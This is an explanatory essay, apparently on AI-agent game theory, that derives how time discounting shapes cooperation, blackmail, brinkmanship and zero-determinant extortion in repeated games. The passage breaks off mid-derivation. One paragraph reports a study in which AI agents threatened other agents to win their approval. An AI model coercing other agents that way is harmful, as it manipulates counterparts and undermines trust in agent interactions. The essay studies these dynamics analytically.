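# How an AI agent's time discounting affects its vulnerability to threats and its capacity to cooperate

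## Discount factors, repeated games and threats

Time discounting means giving a payoff less weight the later it arrives. Game theorists use it to explain why parties who expect to meet again treat each other differently from strangers. An AI agent that gives little weight to the future has little reason to meet a demand now to avoid a threatened harm later. It also has little reason to keep its side of a bargain that requires a sacrifice now for a later benefit. Impatience may therefore protect an agent from extortion, but it may also make the agent less able to cooperate.

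The usual measure of patience is the discount factor, δ. It is the weight, between 0 and 1, that an agent gives to a payoff one round later compared with the same payoff now. A patient agent has a δ near 1, and an impatient agent has a δ well below 1. A payoff two rounds away gets the weight δ², and so on, so a payoff of c in every round forever is worth c/(1 − δ), a formula that Slantchev (2004) derives in *Game Theory*. For example, an endless income of 1 per round is worth 10 at δ = 0.9 and 2 at δ = 0.5.

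### Why the future may count for little

Discussions of "short-sighted" agents often conflate several things, including that an agent cares less about later payoffs, which its own discount factor measures, and that it expects the interaction to stop. If the chance of another round (the continuation probability) is 0.9, even an agent with no time preference should value a payoff due next round at nine tenths of its size, because there is a one in ten chance that the payoff never comes.

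An agent's effective discount factor is its discount factor multiplied by the probability that the game continues. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a continuation probability of 0.9, it is 0.855. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, writes the same product as the continuation probability divided by one plus the agent's rate of time preference. In theory only the product matters, so a very patient agent in a relationship that will probably end tomorrow should act like an impatient one. People do not quite behave that way. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, held the effective discount factor at 0.75 and varied its source. More subjects defected throughout when payoffs shrank over the first few rounds than when a random draw could end the game from the first round on.

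A known last round can prevent cooperation whatever the discount factor δ, even between perfectly patient agents. If both sides know that round 100 is the last, neither has anything to lose by cheating in it. Cheating in round 99 then cannot change what happens in round 100, so both cheat there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Rasmusen compares a game of exactly eight rounds with one that may end at random and lasts eight rounds on average. After seven rounds, players in the fixed game have one round left, while players in the random game still expect eight more. However, *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) shows that even a tiny chance that one's opponent is "irrational" in the right way can restore cooperation in a long but finite game.

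Finally, developers may reward a system only for immediate results during training. The resulting agent may or may not be myopic, meaning that it has δ = 0.

A trained language model has no explicitly specified δ, so researchers have to infer it from the model's choices. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that when language models were given standard choices between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one, their discount rates were three to eight times lower than those of humans, which made them look patient. But this preference was unstable. Step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model more biased towards the present and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. The smaller model also failed a basic consistency test. It was offered $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum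 in ten years, with a deadline that only the first option could meet. It chose the impossible option about half the time, depending largely on where the options appeared in the question. The best commercial models chose correctly in 95 to 100% of cases. For a small model, at least, a single δ is a rough summary of behaviour in one setting, and it would be risky to assume it applies in another.

### The prisoner's dilemma and grim trigger

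The standard model of cooperation under temptation is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, at the same time, to cooperate or to defect. With the payoffs used here, the row player's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are conventionally labelled T, R, P and S. In this example, a player gets T = 5 (temptation) for defecting on a cooperator, R = 3 (reward) for mutual cooperation, P = 1 (punishment) for mutual defection, and S = 0 (sucker) for cooperating alone. In a single round, each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

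Repetition can change this, because a player can make its future conduct depend on what the other does today. The harshest way to do so is grim trigger: cooperate until the other side defects once, then defect for ever. Against a grim-trigger player, cooperating in every round brings 3 per round, worth 3/(1 − δ). Defecting brings 5 at once and then 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

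3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 0.5. In letters, the condition is

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is what a player gains by cheating today, and the denominator is that gain plus the loss it suffers in each later round. Here δ is the effective discount factor, which is the agent's own discount factor multiplied by the probability that the game continues. For an agent whose own discount factor is 0.95, δ is 0.855 if the continuation probability is 0.9, well above the threshold, but only 0.475 if the probability is 0.5, which is below it.

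The threshold need not be one half. In Rasmusen's version of the game, the payoffs are 8, 7, 0 and −2, so an agent gains little by cheating and loses much more later, and a δ of 0.125 is enough to sustain cooperation. Fréchette and Yuksel used one set of payoffs with a threshold of 0.29 and another with a threshold of 0.86. Whether an agent is too impatient to cooperate therefore depends on the bargain as well as the agent.

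The threshold also assumes the harshest punishment and full confidence in the partner, and relaxing either assumption raises it. Suppose the players return to cooperation after a fixed number of rounds of mutual defection. One round of punishment never deters cheating, because the cheat gains 2 now and the loss of 2 in the next round is discounted. Two rounds deter it if δ is at least about 0.62, and longer punishments lower this threshold towards 0.5. Now suppose instead that an agent thinks its partner equally likely to play grim trigger or to defect always. Starting with cooperation then beats constant defection only if δ is at least 0.6, because cooperating risks the sucker's payoff in the first round. Doubts about the partner's patience have a similar effect. According to *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (2014), a player patient enough to cooperate may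 still do better by defecting in the first round if it thinks the other is probably impatient.

Human behaviour follows the condition loosely. Dal Bó found in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* that people playing one another behaved less opportunistically when another round was more likely. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) removed uncertainty about the partner by telling subjects that they faced a computer playing grim trigger. The payoffs put the threshold for cooperation at a continuation probability of 0.5. Among university students in the main experiment, 10% cooperated in the first round when the probability was 0.1, and 76% when it was 0.7. Yet only 1 to 3% of subjects, depending on the group, played as the theory prescribes throughout. Many defected partway through, apparently because they guessed that the game was about to end.

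### What patience makes possible

Patience can also support arrangements other than cooperation at 3 each. By the folk theorem, players who are patient enough can sustain any division of payoffs that the game allows in some equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. Fudenberg and Maskin proved the theorem for discounted games in which the threatened punishments must also be believable. With two players, this version needs no further condition.

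In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player can always secure 1 per round by defecting. Sufficiently patient players can therefore sustain any feasible arrangement that gives each of them an average above 1, including some very unfair ones. Suppose players A and B both cooperate in two rounds out of every five, and in the other three A defects while B cooperates. A averages 4.2 per round and B averages 1.2. If B ever refuses, both defect for ever after, which gives B 1 per round. A sufficiently patient B accepts the arrangement because 1.2 per round for ever is better than 1. If the three bad rounds come in a row, B needs a δ of at least about 0.95 to accept. At δ = 0.7, B would break this arrangement but would still keep to the fair one, in which both players always cooperate, because its threshold is 0.5.

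Patience thus enlarges the set of equilibria, both fair and unfair. More precisely, if the players can coordinate on a shared random draw, every payoff division that is an equilibrium at one δ remains an equilibrium at any higher δ (Wolitzky 2024, *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*). Always defecting also remains an equilibrium, however patient both players are. The theory offers no way to choose among these outcomes, which Slantchev calls troubling. Economists usually assume that the players will settle on an efficient and symmetric one, but Slantchev points out that this assumption is not part of game theory.

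Impatience also doesn't rule out the most unequal outcomes first, so the cooperation an impatient pair can still sustain may be lopsided. With the payoffs used here, the two players can take turns defecting on each other, earning 5 and 0 one round and 0 and 5 the next, once δ reaches 0.25. Steady cooperation requires twice that. But at δ = 0.25, the player whose good round comes second values the arrangement no more than permanent defection, while the player whose good round comes first values it four times as much.

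### The length of a round

Since δ compares one round with the next, it depends on how long a round lasts. People usually state time preference per year. If an agent discounts at a continuous rate r per year and each round takes Δ years, its discount factor per round is e^(−rΔ), the form that Wolitzky uses. An agent with a continuous rate of 50% a year, which is very impatient by the standards of human finance, values a payoff a year away at about 61% of the same payoff today. Its δ is therefore 0.61 if it meets its partner once a year. If they meet every two years, δ is 0.37 and grim trigger fails. If they meet daily, δ is about 0.999, and if they exchange messages every second, it differs from 1 only in the eighth decimal place.

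Two programs that interact quickly can therefore give enough weight to their next thousand rounds for the folk theorem to apply, even if they were designed to give almost none to the next decade. How much speed helps depends on what might end the relationship. If the risk depends on elapsed time, as when the partner may go out of business this year, shorter rounds also reduce the risk per round. If each exchange has a one-in-ten chance of being the last, the effective discount factor cannot exceed 0.9, however short the rounds are.

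Shorter rounds can undermine cooperation when the players cannot see each other's moves. Wolitzky analyzes a partnership in which the only sign of effort is an occasional success. As the rounds get shorter, almost all of them pass without a success, so a round without one reveals almost nothing about whether anyone shirked. In the limit, neither partner makes any effort in any equilibrium where both act alike, however low their discount rate. If shirking instead shows up as an occasional breakdown, cooperation can last. A discount factor of 0.999 therefore helps an agent cooperate only if it can tell whether its partner kept the bargain.

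### Punishment, extortion and credibility

Grim trigger is itself a threat: defect, and lose the benefits of cooperation. What separates it from extortion? The machinery is the same, since in both cases one party makes its later conduct depend on what the other does now. The difference lies in what the threat obtains. The punishment behind fair cooperation holds a player to a bargain that leaves it better off than it would be without the other party. An extortionist uses the prospect of harm to get a payment, or a larger share, that the target would otherwise not give. In the plainest cases, such as blackmail, the target would be better off if the threatener had never turned up. The 4.2 to 1.2 split lies between these. B does gain from dealing with A, by comparison with endless mutual defection, but only the threat of that defection keeps B so far below 3. (An extortionate strategy, a rule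 that guarantees its user a fixed multiple of the other player's gain above mutual defection, also requires a discount factor above a threshold.)

A threat influences a well-informed target only if it is credible, meaning that the threatener would have reason to carry it out if the target refused. Conitzer's *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us* opens with a cartoon in which one self-driving car threatens to tailgate another until the occupant takes the wheel and pulls over. The second car replies that this is a bluff. The reply is plausible if tailgating is risky for the car behind, because once the car in front has refused to move, the car behind would be taking that risk for no gain.

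Grim trigger passes this test easily, because once each side expects the other to defect for ever, defecting is each side's best reply. Punishments that hurt the punisher need more support. In the equilibria that Fudenberg and Maskin construct, a player who fails to punish when it should is punished next, so punishing is the better option if the player cares enough about later rounds. An extortionist who would lose by carrying out a threat likewise has to value some later gain enough to outweigh the loss, such as a reputation that brings in payments from others. Patience can therefore make an agent's own threats credible, as well as making threats against it effective.

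### The trade-off in its simple form

Suppose a threatener demands a payment of 1 now and will otherwise certainly inflict a harm of 5 after n rounds. A target with discount factor δ pays if 5δⁿ is greater than 1. This requires a δ above 0.2 if the harm would come in the next round, and above about 0.85 if it would come after ten rounds. The grim-trigger threshold for cooperation is 0.5 whatever the delay.

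| Discount factor | Pays if harm comes next round | Pays if harm comes in ten rounds | Can sustain cooperation at 3 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | no | no | no |
| 0.3 | yes | no | no |
| 0.7 | yes | no | yes |
| 0.9 | yes | yes | yes |

The top and bottom rows show the usual trade-off, in which an impatient agent resists extortion but forgoes cooperation, while a patient agent cooperates but gives in to extortion. The middle rows don't fit this pattern. At δ = 0.3, the agent gives in to the threat of prompt harm and also loses steady cooperation. At δ = 0.7, it ignores the distant threat and still cooperates. The outcome depends on how soon harm would follow refusal, compared with how soon cooperation is rewarded.

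Discounting does not reduce the weight an agent gives to immediate harm. *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) studies a patient player who faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays one round and cares only about that round. If both sides move at the same time, the short-run players cheat, so the patient player cheats too. If the short-run player moves first and the patient player can respond within the same round, cooperation becomes possible because cheating can be punished immediately. A myopic agent can therefore cooperate when its partner responds quickly enough. By the same reasoning, a threatener can extort a myopic agent if it can carry out the harm before the round ends.

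The table also assumes a single demand and a threat fixed in advance. A threatener who knows that its target ignores distant harm may threaten to inflict the harm sooner, or may not threaten at all. If the target gives in, the threatener may still be able to repeat the demand.

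## A blackmailer who can come back for more

A blackmailer who has been paid once still has the compromising file and may demand more the next time. Choi and Thum (1998) give an example in *The Economics of Repeated Extortion*. Gulf Oil had invested $200 million in South Korea when the ruling party asked it for a $1 million campaign contribution in 1966. Four years later, the party asked for $10 million.

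*Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) studies a threatener who cannot commit to carrying out the threat if the target refuses, or to holding back if the target pays. *Schelling on bargaining*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Helsinki, works through a version played in rounds. Each round, the target chooses how much to pay, which may be nothing. The threatener then either waits for another round or carries out the threat, which ends the game. Carrying it out gives the threatener a payoff of b and reduces the target's payoff by v.

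Suppose the threatener has a file that a newspaper would buy for b = 20, and publication would cost the target v = 100. If the two could sign an enforceable contract, any single payment between 20 and 100 for destroying the file would leave both better off than publication, and neither side's patience would matter. Without a contract, the threatener can take the money and sell the file anyway.

### Why a known last round ruins the arrangement

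Suppose both sides know there are ten rounds. In round 10 the threatener has no later payments to wait for, so it sells the secret for 20 whatever the target has just paid. The target foresees this and pays nothing. In round 9 the threatener can then get 20 now or 20 a round later, so it sells immediately. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so in round 1 the target pays nothing and the threatener sells the secret to the newspaper. The target loses 100, although it would have been willing to pay more than the newspaper's 20.

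A last round alone doesn't cause this unravelling. Choi and Thum's model has only two rounds, yet a corrupt official who sells licences collects money in both. The official can promise nothing about the next round, but the price is binding within each round, so a firm gets a licence if and only if it pays. Shavell and Spier's threatener can't commit even within a round.

### Why a stream of payments can work

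With no last round, the threatener always has something to lose by acting. Suppose the target pays p in every round. The stream is worth p/(1 − δ) to the threatener, and selling the secret is worth b, so the threatener waits if

p/(1 − δ) ≥ b, or p ≥ (1 − δ)b.

For the target, paying for ever costs p/(1 − δ) and refusing costs v at once. It pays if

p/(1 − δ) ≤ v, or p ≤ (1 − δ)v.

Any steady payment between (1 − δ)b and (1 − δ)v can therefore sustain an arrangement in which the victim keeps paying and the blackmailer doesn't carry out the threat. In the example, this range is 2 to 10 per round when δ = 0.9.

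This equilibrium depends on what happens after a refusal. If the target ever pays less than p, the threatener concludes that no more money will come and sells the secret. The target now expects publication whatever it does, so it has no reason to pay. These expectations justify each other, and they can also hold from the first round, so immediate publication remains an equilibrium even though it is worse for both. As with the folk theorem, the theory doesn't determine which outcome occurs.

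The lower limit counts the current payment as a reward for waiting, which makes sense if the target pays only after the round has passed without harm. In the slides' order of moves, the threatener already has the money when it decides whether to carry out the threat. Only later payments can persuade it to wait, so the condition becomes δp/(1 − δ) ≥ b and the lower limit rises to (1 − δ)b/δ, or 2.22 in the example. Leppämäki (2025), in *Money Or Reputation*, finds a comparable margin in another model of blackmail, a premium that compensates the blackmailer for keeping the secret after being paid. The correction is small for a patient threatener, but one with δ = 0 would always take the payment and publish, so no target could buy its silence.

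### Threats that cost something to carry out

Now suppose no newspaper wants the secret and publishing it would expose the threatener to a fine of 20, so b = −20. If the target refuses, the threatener can lose 20 by publishing or lose nothing by keeping quiet. Publishing also ends the game, so it cannot bring in later payments. The threatener therefore keeps quiet, and the target, knowing this, pays nothing. This holds with any number of rounds and any degree of patience.

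The result depends heavily on Shavell and Spier's assumption that the threatener can carry out the threat only once. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who loses something by punishing another can make up the loss in later rounds. Shavell and Spier's threatener has no such chance after carrying out the threat, unless it has a reputation to maintain with other targets.

*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* gives an example that looks far more promising for the extortionist. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money at a cost of $500 to her, and she demands $1,000. She stands to gain twice what she risks, Bob would lose ten times as much from the button as from paying, and the button hurts him twenty times as much as it hurts her. The essay's three rules of thumb all favour Alice. Yet in Shavell and Spier's model she gets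 nothing, because once Bob has refused, pressing the button would cost her $500 and gain her nothing. The ratios matter only if something else makes the threat credible, and the essay leaves open whether anything does.

### When one side is more patient

The slides give both parties the same discount factor. The extension to unequal ones is worked out here and is not theirs, but it is short, because the floor comes entirely from the threatener's calculation and the ceiling entirely from the target's. A steady payment must satisfy

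(1 − δ_threatener)b ≤ p ≤ (1 − δ_target)v.

With b = 20 and v = 100, a target will pay up to 50 a round if its δ is 0.5, up to 10 if its δ is 0.9, and up to 1 if its δ is 0.99. A threatener with δ = 0.9 needs at least 2 a round, or 2.22 if it decides after receiving the payment. It can reach a deal with the first two targets, but the most patient target refuses and suffers the harm of 100.

Each target gives up at most 100 by its own valuation. The impatient one agrees to such large instalments because it gives little weight to later ones. After three rounds at 50 it has handed over 150, more than publication would have cost it, and it still owes 50 in the next round. The threatener, with δ = 0.9, values that stream of payments at 500. For the target with δ = 0.99, even 2 a round for ever costs 200, twice the harm from publication. A large payment at the start wouldn't help this target either,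 because the threatener could sell the secret the next day and would still need 2 a round not to.

Impatience therefore raises what a threatener can extract when harm is immediate, which is the opposite of what the simple trade-off suggests. But patience doesn't make the target safe. In this example, a sufficiently patient target refuses to pay because no payment would end the threat permanently. Its refusal doesn't deter the threatener, who gains 20 from the newspaper, so the target suffers the full harm.

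A deal can become possible again if the threat might lapse. Suppose the secret has a one-in-ten chance of becoming worthless to everyone after each round. The effective discount factors fall from 0.9 to 0.81 for the threatener and from 0.99 to 0.891 for the target. The threatener now needs 3.8 a round, and the target will pay up to 10.9. The very patient target is willing to pay because the end is random, whereas a known end would have ruled out payment.

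### Three limits on this result

The result applies to harm that happens once. If refusal instead brings a loss of 10 in every later round, the total is worth 20 to a target with δ = 0.5 and 100 to one with δ = 0.9. Multiplying each total by 1 − δ gives the most the target would pay per round to meet a steady demand, which is 10 in both cases. Its patience makes no difference because it is comparing a loss each round with a payment each round. *Noisy Screening and Brinkmanship* (Gieczewski, 2023) also models a target that takes a lasting loss if it quits.

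Patience matters again in the same model when the threatener doesn't know how much the target would lose by quitting and small random shocks affect the target's decisions. After a long run of payments, a slightly larger demand carries little risk, because it drives the target away only if the target is close to its limit and the shock is also unfavourable. The threatener therefore keeps asking for a little more, and a myopic target is certain to quit eventually. Gieczewski finds the same outcome for a target that looks ahead but is even slightly less patient than the threatener, provided that the threatener can commit to its demands in advance. Either target may pay for a long time and then suffer the harm anyway. A target that is at least as patient as the threatener reacts early to increases that it expects much later, which gives the threatener a reason to stop raising its demands.

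The third limit concerns the upper end of the range. A threatener who demands 10 when it needs only 2 must be ready to end the relationship over a payment of 9. But 9 is still far better than what the newspaper offers, so the threatener publishes only if it takes the shortfall as a sign that payments will stop. *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) examines a target that can change its payments only smoothly over time. If payments start to fall, the threatener can always wait a little longer while they remain above the floor, so its threat to act earlier is not credible and only the floor is an equilibrium payment. In that setting, the price depends on b and the threatener's own patience, and the target's impatience no longer raises it.

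Schwarz and Sonin, who write about war between countries, also consider payments that make the recipient stronger. In one of their examples, war is initially worth 1 per unit of time to the aggressor, but the tribute needed to prevent it climbs towards about 1.62 because each payment improves the aggressor's prospects. The two sides can still keep the peace if they care only about expected amounts, but they may not be able to if both dislike risk. A weaker side that expects its position to deteriorate may then prefer to fight early, if it is patient enough to care about the later demands.

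### When the harm comes later

So far the target has suffered as soon as it refused. Now let the harm arrive k rounds after refusal, while the threatener still receives b at once. Refusing costs the target δᵏv in present terms, so the most it will pay each round becomes

p ≤ (1 − δ)δᵏv.

The factor 1 − δ is small for patient targets, which count every future instalment. The factor δᵏ is small for impatient ones, which hardly count the harm. The product is greatest where its derivative with respect to δ is zero:

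kδᵏ⁻¹(1 − δ) − δᵏ = 0, which gives δ = k/(k + 1).

The target that will pay most has δ = 0.5 when the harm is one round away and δ of about 0.91 when the harm is ten rounds away. The table shows the most that targets will pay per round when v = 100.

| Target's discount factor | Harm at once | Harm after one round | Harm after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 9 | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 0.05 |
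| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 3.5 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

A threatener who needs payments of 2 a round can reach a deal with the three less patient targets when harm is immediate or one round away. When harm is ten rounds away, only the target with δ = 0.9 will pay enough, because a deal then requires a discount factor between about 0.79 and 0.97. Greater patience always makes a target more willing to meet a single demand to avoid distant harm, but when demands are repeated, a target with intermediate patience is the most vulnerable.

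The value of 1 per round for ever, 1/(1 − δ), is a rough measure of how many rounds ahead an agent looks. It equals k + 1 at the peak, where δ = k/(k + 1), so the target that pays most looks about as far ahead as the harm.

### Immediate and delayed threats to an AI agent

The law separates threats partly by timing. Shavell's *An Economic Analysis of Threats and Their Illegality* (1993) describes robbery as a threat of immediate physical harm and extortion as a threat of future injury to a person or property. For an AI agent, a threat is immediate if the harm would reduce whatever the agent is pursuing before it makes its next decision. An attacker who holds the agent's access keys can delete its working files within seconds of a refusal, and a trading partner's agent can cancel a half-finished exchange just as quickly. An impatient agent has good reason to take such threats seriously.

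Other threats work through people or institutions and take longer to do harm. A blackmailer may threaten to complain to the company that runs the agent, leave a bad rating that will drive away customers, report the agent to a regulator, or have the model retrained or replaced. The delay sometimes depends on what the agent values. A leak of its employer's confidential documents harms the agent immediately if it cares about the documents themselves, but only once customers react if it cares about the employer's profits. Cutting off a data feed harms the agent a little in every later round, and because the loss is lasting, the agent's patience has little effect on how much the blackmailer can demand.

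A short delay can also span many rounds when the agents are software. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to transact too fast for humans to oversee directly. If two agents exchange one message per second, a bad rating that takes effect in a day is 86,400 rounds away. If the rating would do a harm of 100, an agent that looks one minute ahead will pay practically nothing to avoid it, one that looks a day ahead will pay about 37 a day, and one that looks a year ahead will pay about 0.27 a day.

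These calculations assume that the target weighs the threatened harm when deciding whether to give in. Some language models may not. In tests reported in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), AI agents threatened other agents to get their approval, and the agents that refused usually named the threat and said it had no bearing on their assessment. A target that sincerely reasons this way would refuse at any discount factor.

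### Small risks of a disaster

Shavell and Spier find that an extortionist earns nothing from a threat that would leave it worse off if carried out. Schwarz and Sonin show a way around this result. The extortionist takes a visible step that might cause disaster, instead of threatening certain disaster, and can repeat the step if nothing happens. They call this brinkmanship and compare it to firing a shot over someone's head.

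They illustrate the idea with the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London who held secret letters about Louis XV's plans to invade Britain. Publishing the letters would have made d'Eon a despised traitor, so the king at first saw no reason to give in. D'Eon then published a pamphlet with a few fragments of the correspondence and vague hints about the rest. Each hint might have led the English to look for the letters. France granted d'Eon an allowance and permission to stay in England.

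Such a step can be worthwhile for the threatener. Suppose that the target would lose 100 in a disaster and the threatener would lose 20. After each refusal, the threatener takes a step with a 5% chance of causing the disaster, so its expected loss from the step is 1 (5% of 20). There is a 95% chance that disaster is avoided and the target resumes its payments. If the threatener lets the refusal pass instead, the target concludes that it can safely refuse again, and the payments stop for good. At δ = 0.9, payments of p from the next round on are worth 9p, so the step is worthwhile if 0.95 × 9p is at least 1. A payment of only 0.12 a round is enough. If the threatener caused the disaster outright, it would lose 20 and gain nothing.

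Schwarz and Sonin set their model in continuous time, where the threatener can answer a refusal immediately and repeat the risk at frequent intervals. A target that holds out then faces near-certain disaster before long, and the threatener can extract almost everything the target would pay to avoid it. With separate rounds, the target's patience matters again. If q is the chance of disaster per refusal, a calculation like the earlier ones puts the most a target will pay at

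(1 − δ)qv / (1 − (1 − q)δ).

At q = 0.05 and v = 100, the ceiling is 5 a round for a myopic target, 3.4 for one with δ = 0.9 and 0.84 for one with δ = 0.99, compared with 100, 10 and 1 when the harm was certain and immediate. Brinkmanship is therefore much weaker than a certain threat against a myopic target, which considers only a single 5% risk, but only slightly weaker against a patient one, which considers the whole series of future risks. The patient target that refused to pay 2 to the seller of secrets will pay this threatener, who will accept far less.

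The result holds only if the target can observe the risky step. A program that runs a risk inside its own systems gains nothing if the target cannot check that the risk was real. The threatener must also be able to set the risk suitably low and repeat the step without limit. Schwarz and Sonin note that if it can inflict harm only a finite number of times, the target again pays nothing, by backward reasoning from the last round. A button that destroyed Bob's $10,000 in slices of $100 would therefore not solve Alice's problem, since she could press it only a hundred times. Finally, the threatener must care about later payments, because a myopic one would never take a step that leaves it worse off in the short run.

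Even then, payment is only one of many equilibria. In another, the target never pays. In others, the sides actually run the risk. For example, the target stops paying for one month each year, the threatener takes the dangerous step at the end of that month, and payments resume if both sides are lucky. Schwarz and Sonin also assume that each side knows the other's payoffs. *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference* (Hwang, 2025) gives the players private information. In that model, the more risk-seeking proposers engage in brinkmanship, which is likely to fail.

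## Extortion inside a repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an extortioner can hurt the other player simply by defecting. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found that one player can use this to force an unequal split, whatever strategy the other plays. The extortioner cooperates with a probability that depends only on which of the four possible outcomes occurred in the last round. With the right probabilities, its average gain above the mutual-defection payoff is always χ times the other player's, where χ is a number above 1 that the extortioner picks in advance. The target can still raise its own average score, but doing so raises the extortioner's by χ times as much.

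Game theorists had generally assumed that no simple strategy could do this. Press and Dyson called the strategies they found "zero-determinant", after a step in the proof. With the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), some of these strategies can fix the other player's score at any chosen value from 1 to 3. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, is the fair zero-determinant strategy, with χ = 1.

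### The four probabilities

Press and Dyson assumed an endless game without discounting. Ichinose and Masuda (2018), in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, worked out the version in which another round follows with continuation probability w. The extortioner defects in the first round and then follows this rule:

| Last round | w times the probability of cooperating now | That probability when χ = 3, w = 0.9, φ = 1/13 |
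|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 1 − 2φ(χ − 1) | 10/13, about 0.77 |
| Extortioner cooperated, target defected | 1 − φ(4χ + 1) | 0 |
| Extortioner defected, target cooperated | φ(χ + 4) | 70/117, about 0.60 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 |

The number φ sets how strongly the extortioner reacts to a single round. All four rows come from one formula. Let x and y be the extortioner's and the target's gains in the last round, counted from the mutual-defection payoff of 1. Let c be 1 if the extortioner cooperated in that round and 0 if it defected. Then

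w × (probability of cooperating now) = c + φ(x − χy).

After mutual cooperation, for instance, c is 1 and both gains are 2, so the right-hand side is 1 + φ(2 − 2χ), as in the first row.

We can see why this fixes the ratio by adding up the formula over all rounds, weighting each round by the chance that play gets that far (1, w, w² and so on). The left-hand side becomes the extortioner's expected amount of cooperation from the second round onwards, and the c terms add up to its expected amount from the first round onwards. These totals are equal because the extortioner never cooperates in the first round. The remaining term, φ times the total of x − χy, must therefore be zero, so the extortioner's total gain is exactly χ times the target's.

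This argument holds however the target chooses its moves, so a target that remembers the last thousand rounds can't get a better ratio than one that remembers a single round. The extortioner must, however, defect in the first round. If it sometimes cooperated first, the two totals would differ and the target would get more than the intended share. Because extortioners open by defecting, two who meet defect forever and get 1 each.

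### How much repetition extortion needs

The rule works only if every number in it is a genuine probability, between 0 and 1. After mutual cooperation, the probability must not exceed 1, so

1 − 2φ(χ − 1) ≤ w, or φ ≥ (1 − w)/(2(χ − 1)).

After the target has defected on a cooperating extortioner, the probability must not fall below 0, so

1 − φ(4χ + 1) ≥ 0, or φ ≤ 1/(4χ + 1).

Some φ satisfies both conditions if (1 − w)/(2(χ − 1)) ≤ 1/(4χ + 1), which rearranges to

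w ≥ (2χ + 3)/(4χ + 1).

The probability in the third row must also not exceed 1, which requires w ≥ (χ + 4)/(3χ + 2). With these payoffs, this condition is never stricter than the earlier one. For χ = 3, it gives a limit of 7/11, or about 0.64, while the earlier limit is 9/13, or about 0.69. The result agrees with the general condition that Ichinose and Masuda derive.

As χ grows, the required w falls towards 0.5 but never reaches it, so no extortionate strategy exists at a continuation probability of 0.5 or below. Grim trigger has the same threshold. The match is partly a coincidence of the payoffs, because Ichinose and Masuda's general limit is the larger of two fractions:

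(T − R)/(T − P) and (P − S)/(R − S).

The first is the grim-trigger threshold, here 0.5. The second, here one third, is the lowest discount factor at which a player will accept the sucker's payoff once in return for mutual cooperation in every later round. The second threshold matters because an extortioner always defects in the first round, so a target that wants the extortioner to cooperate has to cooperate before it does.

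Mild extortion needs more repetition than harsh extortion. When χ is close to 1, the first row of the rule is also close to 1, and dividing it by w gives a probability above 1 unless w is close to 1 too. The exactly fair ratio, χ = 1, would require no discounting. The table lists the lowest workable w for several values of χ and the average scores if the target always cooperates.

| χ | Lowest continuation probability | Target's average | Extortioner's average |
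|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 2.54 | 3.31 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 2.25 | 3.50 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 1.91 | 3.73 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 1.59 | 3.94 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 1.31 | 4.13 |

In short relationships, extortion is therefore possible only if the extortioner demands a large share of the gains (a high χ), which gives the target little reason to cooperate. In the limit of very large χ, Press and Dyson's target would get a payoff of 1 whatever it did. Ichinose and Masuda find that the same minimum w applies to "generous" strategies, which ensure that their user bears the larger share of any shortfall below mutual cooperation.

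### A target that always cooperates

Take χ = 3, w = 0.9 and φ = 1/13, the values in the last column of the first table. If the target always cooperates, its score depends only on how often the extortioner does. Call that share f, with each round weighted by the chance that play reaches it. The target gets 3 when the extortioner cooperates and 0 when it defects, so it averages 3f. The extortioner gets 3 or 5, so it averages 5 − 2f. The extortioner's gain must be three times the target's:

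(5 − 2f) − 1 = 3(3f − 1), which gives f = 7/11.

The target averages 21/11 (about 1.91) and the extortioner 41/11 (about 3.73). Press and Dyson report the same two scores for χ = 3 in the endless game. Neither w nor φ appears in the calculation, so neither changes these scores when the target fully cooperates, though they do affect whether the strategy exists and how fast the extortioner reacts.

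The target, like player B in the earlier 4.2 to 1.2 split, earns more than under mutual defection but much less than with a fair partner.

### When impatience makes a target refuse

In Ichinose and Masuda's model, players discount future payoffs only because the game may end. A target that also prefers earlier payoffs has an effective discount factor δ below the continuation probability w, so the extortioner's ratio no longer describes how that target values its payoffs. The target may prefer to defect throughout.

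Suppose the target has been defecting and considers cooperating for one round. The extortioner is defecting too, so the target gets 0 instead of 1. In the next round the extortioner cooperates with probability 70/117, and the target, which has gone back to defecting, then gets 5 instead of 1. After that defection the extortioner defects for certain, so the episode is over. Cooperating once is worthwhile if

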